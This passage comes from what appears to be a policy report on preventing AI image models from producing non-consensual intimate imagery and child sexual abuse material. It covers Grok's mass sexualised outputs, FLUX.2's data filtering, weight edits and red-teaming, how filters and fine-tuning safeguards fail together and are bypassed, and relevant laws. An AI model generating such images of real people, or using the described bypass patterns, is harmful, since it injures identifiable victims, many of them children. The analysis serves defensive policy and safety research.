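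The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised, and extrapolated to about three million sexualised images in total. Its broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of another sample of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

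None of these estimates is an exact count of NCII, since some images may have shown invented people or users who had posted pictures of themselves. But if only a tenth of the images in the lowest estimate were non-consensual, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

A researcher who counted Grok's images over 24 hours found about 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that the other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour combined. These figures cover only images posted where a researcher could count them, and nobody knows how many more images people made on their own computers with open-weight models.

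Kamachee and colleagues note that xAI had deliberately enabled sexual content in its video generator. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users.

X eventually tightened the controls. On 8 January it restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private through Grok's own app and website.

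Some abuse also continued in public. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and analysed some 50,000 in which Grok generated an image. About 3% produced NCII. Of the targets, 81% appeared to be women and 23% were private individuals. The 3% is not directly comparable with the 41% and 65% from January, because it counts only cases where a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. It may also be slightly low, because the team could no longer retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images.

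The operator of a hosted model can fix it, but this protects people only if the operator does so. In October 2026, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

### Friction and substitution

Developers who release a model without safeguards can argue that unsafe models already exist. A person who wants to make NCII can use an old copy of Stable Diffusion 1 instead of a safer successor. On this view, filtering a new model makes it worse for legitimate users without protecting anyone.

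Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They argue that friction (extra effort, cost or risk) reduces total harm even if determined people can overcome it. They point out that many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They also cite research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the pirated content.

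The piracy comparison is imperfect because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who cannot generate NCII of a classmate has no legal way to obtain it and must give up or look elsewhere. Most teenagers also use ready-made applications rather than downloading and fine-tuning models themselves. Many of these applications run on derivatives of open-weight models, so safeguards in the original model mostly create work for the applications' skilled developers.

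For CSAM, Ó Ciardha and colleagues give a psychological reason to expect friction to deter some people. They draw on a theory of sexual offending that separates a person's motivation from the circumstances that make it easier to act. Models that people can run privately, anonymously and with little effort may lead some people to offend who otherwise would not have. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how many people it applies to. They also acknowledge that older, unfiltered models are still easy to obtain.

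The Grok episode is stronger evidence that ease of use matters. Fontana and colleagues write that making and spreading NCII used to require obtaining a tool, finding pictures of the target, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all four. Open-weight models had been able to make such images for more than three years, yet the number on X rose by millions within days. Publicity from Musk's posts contributed, so convenience does not explain the whole increase, but the technology had evidently already been available to most of the people involved.

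The best evidence against friction concerns websites. In May 2025 one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing non-consensual intimate imagery. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums over 48 weeks. It used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to predict how many deepfake posts would have appeared without the closure and the bill. Activity matched or exceeded the prediction on all three forums, with more posts and requests and, in some cases, more new contributors.

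This shows that people can move quickly when similar sites are available, but not whether total activity rose or fell. The study did not compare the increase on the three forums with the activity lost when the large site closed. On one forum, the increase began before either event. The closure removed a place to share images but not the tools for making them.

The disagreement is mostly about how many people switch. Suppose a safeguard stops 1,000 people from using a new model. If 900 of them use an older model instead and make as many images as before, the group's total falls by 10%. If only 300 switch, it falls by 70%. If all of them switch to something more convenient, the total could rise. Other unsafe models therefore weaken the case for a safeguard only to the extent that people switch to them and that they work as well as the new model would have.

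The effect of releasing a model without safeguards probably changes as models improve. When Stable Diffusion 2 came out, version 1 was only three months old and nearly as good for many purposes, so users lost little by switching back. A model released without safeguards today could offer greater realism, better video or less need for fine-tuning than existing models. The surge of add-ons after Flux was released suggests that such improvements attract new use.

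To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow people across services instead of counting derivatives of one model. They had a chance to do this when Grok was restricted in January 2026. If requests on other services had risen by about as much as they fell on X, that would have supported the substitution argument. A much smaller rise would have supported friction. None of the Grok studies measured this.

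Child-protection hotlines and police could also record which model produced each image they find, when they can identify the model. Comparing records from before and after a filtered release would show whether its users had made fewer images or had gone back to an older model. Researchers would also need to survey victims and teenagers, because many images never reach a hotline. Finally, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with filtered data, and ask vetted testers with limited time and skill to add a harmless missing concept. This would measure how many people give up, which existing fine-tuning experiments do not.

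## The three layers combined in one release

Most of the experiments above tested one control at a time. Black Forest Labs used all three in one release, FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters and came out in November 2025. The other four, called [klein], have between 4 and 9 billion parameters and can run on home computers. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards and the results of outside tests. Those results apply only to FLUX.2, and the company has since released a third generation, which includes the open-weight model described in its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

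### The safeguards in FLUX.2

Before training, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the data. It also removed known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. This filtering should also make NCII of adults harder to produce, unlike the removal of children's pictures that Creţu and colleagues tested.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well this filter worked. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry shows no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], and Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes the filtering in general terms.

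After the main training run, the company edited the models' weights by fine-tuning them several times to suppress certain concepts. It does not name the method. The fine-tuning covered uploaded pictures as well as text prompts, which matters because FLUX.2 can copy a person's likeness from a photograph without personalisation.

The third layer is filters and rules about using them. Black Forest Labs supplies filters for FLUX.2 [dev] that check inputs and outputs for sexual and copyright-infringing content. On its hosted service, the company also uses filters from Hive and Microsoft to block CSAM and NCII.

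Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers the 9-billion-parameter [klein] models, prohibits CSAM, NCII and the removal of protections, and ends automatically if a user breaks it. It also requires users either to run filters or review pictures for unlawful content before distributing them. Someone who never shares their pictures could arguably meet this requirement without a filter, although making NCII or CSAM would still break the licence. Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers of [dev] at random to verify that they filter or review, but it can't check deployers it doesn't know about.

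The two 4-billion-parameter models have a much looser licence, Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people make. On the page for one of them, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs encourages deployers to use filters but does not require them to. The page has a list of prohibited uses, including NCII, followed by a statement that nothing on the page restricts the licence. The company also recommends this model for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

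### What Cinder tested

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to red-team the models (attack them to find weaknesses). Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and Black Forest Labs used the results to improve its fine-tuning and decide whether to release each model. Cinder also ran the tests on leading open-weight models from other companies.

The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for prohibited images directly and others disguised the request. Tests with uploaded pictures included attempts to undress people or make them look younger. For NCII, human labellers considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the picture, and other sexual or abusive features. Their judgements reflect the actual harms more closely than a NudeNet score, which is based on detecting body parts and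 does not measure whether a person is recognisable.

The five FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as the other leading open-weight models, and 77% to 98% fewer than earlier versions of the same models. The [klein] models, which the company expected to be the most widely used on home computers, produced the fewest. The company approved the looser licence for the smallest models after seeing the final results.

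These are substantial improvements, and few open-weight developers have published anything comparable. But the company gives only relative rates, so nobody can calculate how many attempts an adversary would need. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competing model produces a prohibited image 30% of the time and a FLUX.2 model 3%. An adversary would need 99 attempts with the FLUX.2 model for a 95% chance of success. If the rates were 1% and 0.1%, also a tenfold improvement, they would need 2,995. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is more informative here because it gives the actual share of test prompts that led to unsafe pictures, although those results include the effect of filters.

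Reductions of 98% to 77% left from 2% to 23% of the original violations, so the weakest result left more than 11 times as large a share as the strongest. Black Forest Labs attributes these reductions to the fine-tuning. The figures do not measure the effect of the data filter, which the company could have isolated only by training another model on unfiltered data.

Cinder's independence is limited. Its client decided what to publish, and Cinder's tests both guided the fine-tuning and measured its success. Testing by a second firm with its own prompts could show whether the improvement extends to new kinds of attack.

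### What the tests left out

The most important omission is resistance to fine-tuning, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges the evaluation could not directly measure. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models, because an adversary would need more expertise, data and computing power. That may be true, but the company gives no measurements to support it. Even defences designed to resist tampering have mostly delayed relearning rather than prevented it, and Black Forest Labs does not describe its own fine-tuning as designed for that purpose.

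There is little independent evidence to fill the gap. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), a study of how to modify trained models, found that the 4-billion-parameter [klein] model drew clothing when asked for a nude picture of a fictional adult, while a modified copy left the clothing out. One request cannot establish a success rate, but the result suggests that the safeguards had not removed all of the model's ability to draw nudity.

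Runway, known for its video models, has described similar safeguards. *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company uses fingerprint matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving adults or minors out of its training data. Runway also tests its models before release as far as the law allows. Outsiders can learn from such descriptions which controls a developer uses, but they would need failure rates to judge how well the controls work together.

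### How the layers combine

All the rates in this part are invented. Suppose a model with filtered data and edited weights produces a prohibited image in 2% of attempts, and a filter misses 5% of those images. A user of the hosted model then succeeds in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of attempts. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the filter, which raises the rate to 2%. If they also fine-tune the model, the rate might rise to 25%. The attempts formula gives the following results.

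| Situation | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a filter | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| Local copy without the filter | 2% | 149 | 12 minutes |
| Local copy after fine-tuning | 25% | 11 | 55 seconds |

Five seconds per image is realistic for a current model. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein takes about four seconds per image on one consumer graphics card and under nine seconds on a cheaper one. The last row does not include fine-tuning time.

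Improving one layer protects against some users but not others. If a better filter misses only 1% of prohibited images, the hosted user needs about 15,000 attempts, but the local user still needs 149. If the developer instead halves the model's own rate to 1%, the hosted user needs about 6,000 attempts and the local user 299. Neither improvement changes the last row if fine-tuning still raises the rate to 25%.

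The table understates the protection on a hosted model, because the operator can act on what the filter catches. In 2,995 attempts, the model would produce about 60 prohibited images, and the filter would catch about 57 of them. If the operator closes an account after the third catch, the user gets a prohibited image only when the filter misses at least one of the first three, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Planning to make more attempts on the same account does not improve those odds, but opening a new account gives the user another try.

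### Why layers fail together

Multiplying 2% by 5% gives the right answer only if 5% is the filter's miss rate on the prohibited images that this model produces in response to these prompts. In general,

P(success) = P(model produces the image) × P(filter misses it, given that the model produced it)

A developer may know only how often the filter misses images in a general test set, whose images can be much easier to detect. Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one prompt in ten is difficult for both layers. The model produces a prohibited image for 20% of the difficult prompts and none of the others, so its average rate is 2%. The filter misses half of the images from difficult prompts and catches all the others. If one in ten images in its test set comes from a difficult prompt, its measured miss rate is 5%.

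These averages are the same as before, so multiplying them again gives 0.1%. But every prohibited image now comes from a difficult prompt, and the filter misses half of them. The true success rate is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, and an adversary needs 299 attempts rather than 2,995. An adversary who discovers which prompts are difficult and uses only those succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and needs 29 attempts.

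In practice, the layers' failures are likely to overlap. A model that has learned to suppress obvious nudity may fail mainly by producing unusual or ambiguous pictures, which are also harder for a filter to recognise. A developer may use the same detector to clean the training data and to check finished pictures, which gives both layers the same gaps. Adversaries also keep the prompts that get through the whole system, so over time their prompts concentrate on the weaknesses the layers share.

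Filters from different companies can also have similar weaknesses, such as responding much more to the text of a request than to the picture. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave image-editing systems 5,940 combinations of a picture and an instruction. Google's system refused 87.1% of requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%.

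Suppose an operator required approval from both systems. If the systems decided independently, 59% of the neutral edits to unsafe pictures would pass (0.758 × 0.776). If they tended to allow the same pictures, as many as 76% could pass, in which case the second system would add almost nothing. Yang and colleagues did not measure this overlap. They also counted accepted requests, which do not always produce harmful pictures. Both systems were more sensitive to sexual pictures than to other kinds, so the shared weakness may be smaller for NCII than these averages suggest.

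Black Forest Labs reports that further work with Cinder on FLUX.2 suggested standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining violations. This is the right test if the filters were run on images that the finished models produced. But the company does not publish the filter's miss rate on those images, and the result applies only where someone runs the filter.

### Who controls the machine

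The same weights can have different protection depending on where they run. Yang and colleagues tested one open-weight image editor through its developer's hosted service and on their own hardware. The hosted service blocked 7.2% of edits with harmful instructions, while the local copy blocked none. Hosting gave the operator a chance to block harmful edits, but it rarely did. The service returned error messages for blocked edits, so the researchers could not tell how it chose which edits to block.

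Black Forest Labs runs the filters for FLUX.2 on its own service, but when another company builds [dev] into a product, that company controls the filter. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require such companies to filter or review pictures and to report how many they generate. Black Forest Labs can also require particular filters or tell a company to delete the model. But it acknowledges in the terms that it has "no control over your content filtering", so it depends on the other company to do the filtering.

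On a privately owned computer, where people usually run the smallest models, only the data filtering and the weight edits are sure to apply. In June 2026, ASUS began putting the 4-billion-parameter [klein] model on new laptops, where it works without an internet connection, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 is now on device* (2026). A filter in ASUS's app would not stop an owner who downloads the same weights and runs them in another program. The number of attempts that person needs depends on the model's own success rate and how much fine-tuning raises it. Black Forest Labs has published neither figure.

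## Duties on developers before weights are released

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't patch the copies that others have downloaded and usually can't see how people use them. Most of what a regulator could usefully ask of the developer therefore has to happen before release. The main candidates are filtering the training data and documenting the process, safety fine-tuning, testing the model under fine-tuning as well as prompting, releasing access in stages, and publishing the results.

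Few developers report taking these steps. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models disclosed in their technical reports, licences and emails.

| Measure | Developers who mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 |
| Safety fine-tuning, weight edits or tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can produce sexual content | 2 |
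| Testing the model under fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A licence that mentions NCII | 5 |

The most common measure, a licence term, is also among the hardest to enforce. Developers may have taken measures they did not report, and Kamachee and colleagues searched only for reports in English. But Casper and colleagues found similar results in the documents for 16 open-weight models, most of them language models. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests under tampering, and none of the documents mentioned staged release.

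### Filtering and safety fine-tuning

Two findings support a duty to filter out adult sexual content. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, removing unsafe images cut nudity in generated images by 40% without lowering image quality. People also made very few sexual derivatives of Stable Diffusion 2, although many went back to version 1. Neither finding shows that filtering withstands fine-tuning, and the Sprigatito experiment suggests that even a perfect filter would not. The duty would mainly protect against people who only write prompts, while anyone else trying to produce such content would have to do some extra work.

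Filters vary so much that, without documentation, outsiders can't tell why one failed, as with Alibaba's filter for Wan. A useful record would define the filtered concept, give the detector's miss rate on labelled pictures, and estimate how many pictures of the concept remained in the training data. Creţu and colleagues published all of this for their own filters, so it is feasible.

Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's record of what data it excluded. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could one day let a developer prove that it had excluded certain data without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing, so for now a regulator would need access to the developer's files.

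There is strong evidence that safety fine-tuning works against ordinary prompts, but the evidence that it resists deliberate relearning is weak. Weight edits often reduce the rate at which ordinary prompts produce prohibited content to a few per cent, but a few hundred steps of training on that content can undo much of the reduction. The experiments with SHACE suggest that developers could largely meet a middle standard, under which a safeguard should survive customisation for harmless purposes. For example, teaching a model to draw someone's dog should not cause it to produce nudity. Developers could reasonably be required to measure and report a model's resistance to deliberate relearning, but not to guarantee it.

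### Testing under fine-tuning

Tests that use only prompts simulate the threat to a hosted model. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such tests miss much of the threat to an open-weight model, because fine-tuned derivatives contribute heavily to misuse.

The computing time these tests need is not a good reason to skip them. Even if fine-tuning a current model took a hundred times as long as in Creţu and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 steps would take about 27 hours, which is a short time for a company that has just trained the model. Choosing the tests is harder. Casper and colleagues report that no standard procedure exists, that results are sensitive to the training settings, and that developers could pass a narrow test with a superficial safeguard. Such a safeguard would be less likely to pass if an outside tester chose several kinds of modification to try.

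A clean result also proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a tester makes n attempts and gets no prohibited picture. The tester can then be 95% confident that the success rate r is below the value that solves

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

The same equation gives the number of attempts an adversary needs for a 95% chance of success. After 3,800 unsuccessful attempts, about as many as in Black Forest Labs' evaluation of FLUX.2, a tester could therefore conclude only that an adversary using similar prompts probably needs more than 3,800 attempts, or 5.3 hours at five seconds each. To support a claim that the adversary needs 20 years, the tester would need 20 years of machine time, though many machines could share the work. The calculation holds only for the version of the model tested, so it has to be repeated after fine-tuning.

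### Staged access

With staged access, a developer gives the model to a limited group or hosts it for a while before publishing the weights. Delay has a clear advantage because the developer cannot take the weights back once they are published.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers offer fine-tuning on a hosted model before releasing its weights, to see what people try to teach it. They expect that developers who want realistic observations would leave the training data unrestricted, so users would have little reason to hide their intentions. This might work for lawful adult content. But no responsible operator could knowingly let customers train a model on CSAM or NCII, and the customers most likely to try can wait until the weights are released.

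A trial also has to be large, and someone has to check it for the relevant kinds of misuse. If a form of misuse appears in one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including even one case. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions. Stability AI ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1, but reportedly did not use it to look for NCII.

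The best evidence for central control comes from DALL-E 2. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers in 2022, with filtered training data, prompt filters and account suspensions. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful use of it to make NCII of individuals at scale. This supports hosting a model instead of releasing its weights, which is a much bigger restriction than hosting it for a few months before release.

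Intermediate forms of access are not yet practical for image models. A developer could keep some of the network's layers on its own server, but the user's computer would have to exchange data with the server at every denoising step, and skilled users might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing tools can handle encrypted models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas the denoising network of FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion.

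Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may burden academics and small companies more than large companies, since smaller developers may not already have a hosting service.

### Publishing the results

People outside a company can't compare safeguards unless the company publishes figures. The large gap in how well OpenAI's CSAM classifier detects abuse of Black children became public because OpenAI reported it.

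This example also shows why voluntary disclosure tends to be rare. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a developer who discloses more invites criticism that silent competitors avoid. Requiring every developer to disclose would remove this disadvantage. Developers could do so without helping adversaries by publishing success rates, numbers of attempts and general types of modification, and sharing the details only with vetted testers.

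### What is binding and what is voluntary

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, added NCII and CSAM to the practices its AI Act prohibits. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. The table lists these laws alongside other rules and promises that affect developers of image models.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks before release |
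|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Binding since 2 December 2026 | Reasonable and adequate safeguards against NCII and CSAM |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Documentation and a summary of training data, with safety duties only for the most advanced models |
| EU general-purpose code of practice | Voluntary | One way to meet the duties in the row above |
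| UK testing defence | Enacted, but depends on regulations | Nothing, but it can make testing lawful |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Binding state law | Reasonable safeguards against deepfakes |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Recommended ways to assess and reduce misuse |
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles | Voluntary pledge | Separation of training data, and child-safety evaluation |

### The EU prohibition

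The new EU prohibition is the closest thing to a general pre-release duty. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). It covers any AI system intended to make NCII or CSAM. It also covers a general system if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, a user can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

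The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not rules, list data cleaning, refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The word "demonstrably" implies that a developer needs test results, though the regulation does not prescribe a test. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases in this context. A developer who can't patch existing copies might have to publish a safer version or stop distributing the old one.

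The regulation does not define what counts as a significant technical modification. Leaving out a filter takes almost no effort, so a developer who relies on a removable filter alone is probably in a weak position. Fine-tuning is less clear because it changes the weights, which sounds significant, but it can take minutes, and loading someone else's add-on file takes even less time. The prohibition will require little tamper resistance if regulators treat all of these changes as significant, but few open-weight image models may comply if regulators treat none of them that way.

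It is also unclear when the rule covers weights published on their own. The prohibition applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the rule to cover some of them, but a company that turns the weights into an application might bear more responsibility than the company that trained them.

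### Do image models count as general-purpose?

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, together indicate that a model is general-purpose. The law firm Freshfields notes that this is only an indication. A narrow tool such as an image upscaler does not qualify even above the threshold, and a sufficiently versatile model can qualify below it.

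Large image models very probably reach the threshold. As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of input. If a network with 32 billion parameters, the size of FLUX.2 [dev]'s, divides each training picture into about 4,000 tokens, one picture takes

6 × 32 billion × 4,000 ≈ 8 × 10^14 operations

The model would pass 10^23 floating-point operations after training on about 130 million pictures, counting repeats, and training sets can contain billions of pictures. A 4-billion-parameter model would need about a billion, so it is less certain to reach that threshold.

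Passing this threshold brings few safety duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explains that the code of practice covers transparency and copyright for all providers, but sets safety and security requirements only for the most advanced models, known as models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 32-billion-parameter model would need to train on about 13 billion pictures to reach that level. This is possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did unless the developer publishes its training compute.

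The duties for general-purpose models are binding, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The code is voluntary, and a provider can comply in other ways. Under the 2026 regulation, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Openly licensed models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify. FLUX.2 [dev] has such a licence, while the smallest FLUX.2 models have the permissive Apache licence and could qualify. A developer may therefore have fewer documentation duties for permissively licensed models, over which it keeps the least control.

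### Permission to test in the UK

Developers will find it hard to meet a duty to prevent CSAM if testing for it is a crime. The British charity CARE describes in *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) how the risk of criminal liability stopped UK developers from carrying out such tests. The government responded with a new defence for authorised testers. According to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the defence covers CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

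This testing did not become lawful as soon as the Act passed. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the defence lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made for child abuse, for purposes such as testing what models can do. An organisation therefore cannot rely on the defence until regulations cover it. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act* confirms that the government is bringing the Act into force in stages.

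Once the legal defence works, researchers could replace some of the harmless stand-ins they now use with direct measurements, but it does not oblige anyone to test. The EU regulation, by contrast, requires safeguards but leaves permission to test partly to national law. Its recitals accept legitimate red-teaming for CSAM where national law provides a defence. In a country without one, a developer might have to prevent an outcome that it cannot lawfully test for.

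### Rules and promises elsewhere

In April 2025, the US state of Arkansas passed a law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues cite it as an example of a law that targets models as well as the images people make with them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) covers ways to prevent AI-generated CSAM and NCII, including data filtering and red-teaming. A separate NIST document on managing the misuse of powerful models reached a second public draft in January 2025. The Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles are also voluntary, although companies have publicly pledged to follow them. The principles include separating pictures of children from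 adult sexual content and evaluating models for child safety before release.

Black Forest Labs says that its safeguards incorporate best practices from NIST, Thorn and the British regulator Ofcom, so voluntary guidance can influence a company that is willing to follow it, though it has less effect on others. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one of whom works for Thorn, report that developers across the industry do not consistently curate their training data to prevent CSAM.

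### The case for and against open release

Any of these duties could delay or discourage the release of open-weight models, which would hurt researchers and small companies. Researchers needed access to weights for nearly every test of a weight edit or a data filter described so far. Open weights also let small companies build products without depending on a few large providers. Black Forest Labs, which has a commercial interest in the argument, reports that its founding team contributed three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total.

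People who run a model at home keep their prompts and photographs off a company's servers. This benefits someone making abuse material as much as someone editing family pictures or medical images.

The conflict over artistic freedom is harder to resolve, because a model uses much the same abilities to draw lawful and unlawful nudity. The EU prohibition leaves room for consensual images, for nudes of people who are not identifiable and for unrealistic art. A hosted service could try to check whether the person in a picture has consented, but a developer can't do this once the weights are on a private computer. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to leave in the ability to draw nudity or weaken it for everyone, including artists and consenting adults. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and note that some countries may protect consensual sexual images as free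 expression.

The victims on the other side are identifiable, and many are children. In a survey by Thorn that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one minor in ten knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. The victims gain nothing from the model's release and can't undo its effects, because the images and the weights can keep circulating. An artist who loses a feature has other tools, including older models. This is a good reason to give the victims' interests more weight when a safeguard is effective and imposes little burden, but a weaker reason when it burdens artists heavily and an abuser can remove it in an hour.

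Casper et al. and Kamachee et al. both argue for better safeguards on powerful open-weight models rather than prohibition. Casper et al. add that these safeguards could help open models avoid a backlash.

### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if they release the model minus the expected harm if they don't. This test has some merit, because withholding a model that is no better at making NCII than existing ones deprives legitimate users of it and protects few victims. Black Forest Labs applied the test when it compared FLUX.2 with other companies' open-weight models.

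But a low failure rate relative to other models does not mean that a release adds little harm. A model that produces prohibited pictures as often as its predecessors, but makes them more realistic or needs fewer photographs of the victim, may attract people who would not have used the older models. The rise in add-ons for depicting real people after the release of Flux is consistent with this.

The main objection is that the test lets standards drift downwards, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose regulators accept any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. If each release uses the full allowance, the permitted risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). The test can also keep standards low. If ten companies have equally unsafe models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change little, although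 safeguards on all ten might change a lot. Kamachee and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a pretext for a race to the bottom.

A regulator can limit the drift by fixing the baseline at a certain date or by setting an absolute limit on failure rates. The EU's standard compares a developer's safeguards with the state of the art instead of with the least safe model on the market, so when one company shows that a better safeguard works, the others have to catch up. That could favour large companies, which can afford to keep up. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, but regulators and courts have yet to decide what is reasonable for a small developer that publishes its weights.

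## Rules for hosts, services and users after release

Once a model's weights are public, preventing misuse depends mostly on people other than its developer. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which many people modify a model, a few large sites host the results, and services built on them reach the public. The hosting sites are an obvious place to intervene because so many people depend on them. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models and add-on files, tried to intervene in 2025.

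### The Civitai ban and the re-uploads

Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but it allowed add-ons that reproduced a real person's likeness. After its payment processors put pressure on it, the site first stopped people from earning money from real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

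Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models of real people. Some users had already begun organising an archive, and the delay let them copy more. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face under generic names, with a separate index listing whom each one depicted. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the Hugging Face copies were about a tenth of them or fewer.

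Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the files still available more than a week after 404 Media's report, including one explicitly intended for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. Kamachee and colleagues report that some files stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests to remove them.

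The ban made the files harder to find, because someone who once browsed a catalogue with example pictures now had to know about the index. 404 Media expected this to hamper NCII production significantly, at least for a while, but nobody has measured whether people made fewer images. The number of surviving files is a poor measure of the ban's effect, because if the archivists saved the most popular files first, a tenth of the files could account for most of the earlier use. The ban also did not affect the millions of copies people had already downloaded.

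The archivists needed a second large site with looser rules. If Hugging Face had adopted Civitai's ban and checked new uploads against a list of the deleted files, the archivists would have had to find another host, perhaps a smaller or less reliable one. Moderation by one site therefore achieves much less than the same moderation by several. Kamachee and colleagues describe an earlier change of hosts. Many early tools for making NCII were on GitHub, a site for sharing software, before distribution shifted to Civitai and Hugging Face.

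### How hosts can find prohibited files

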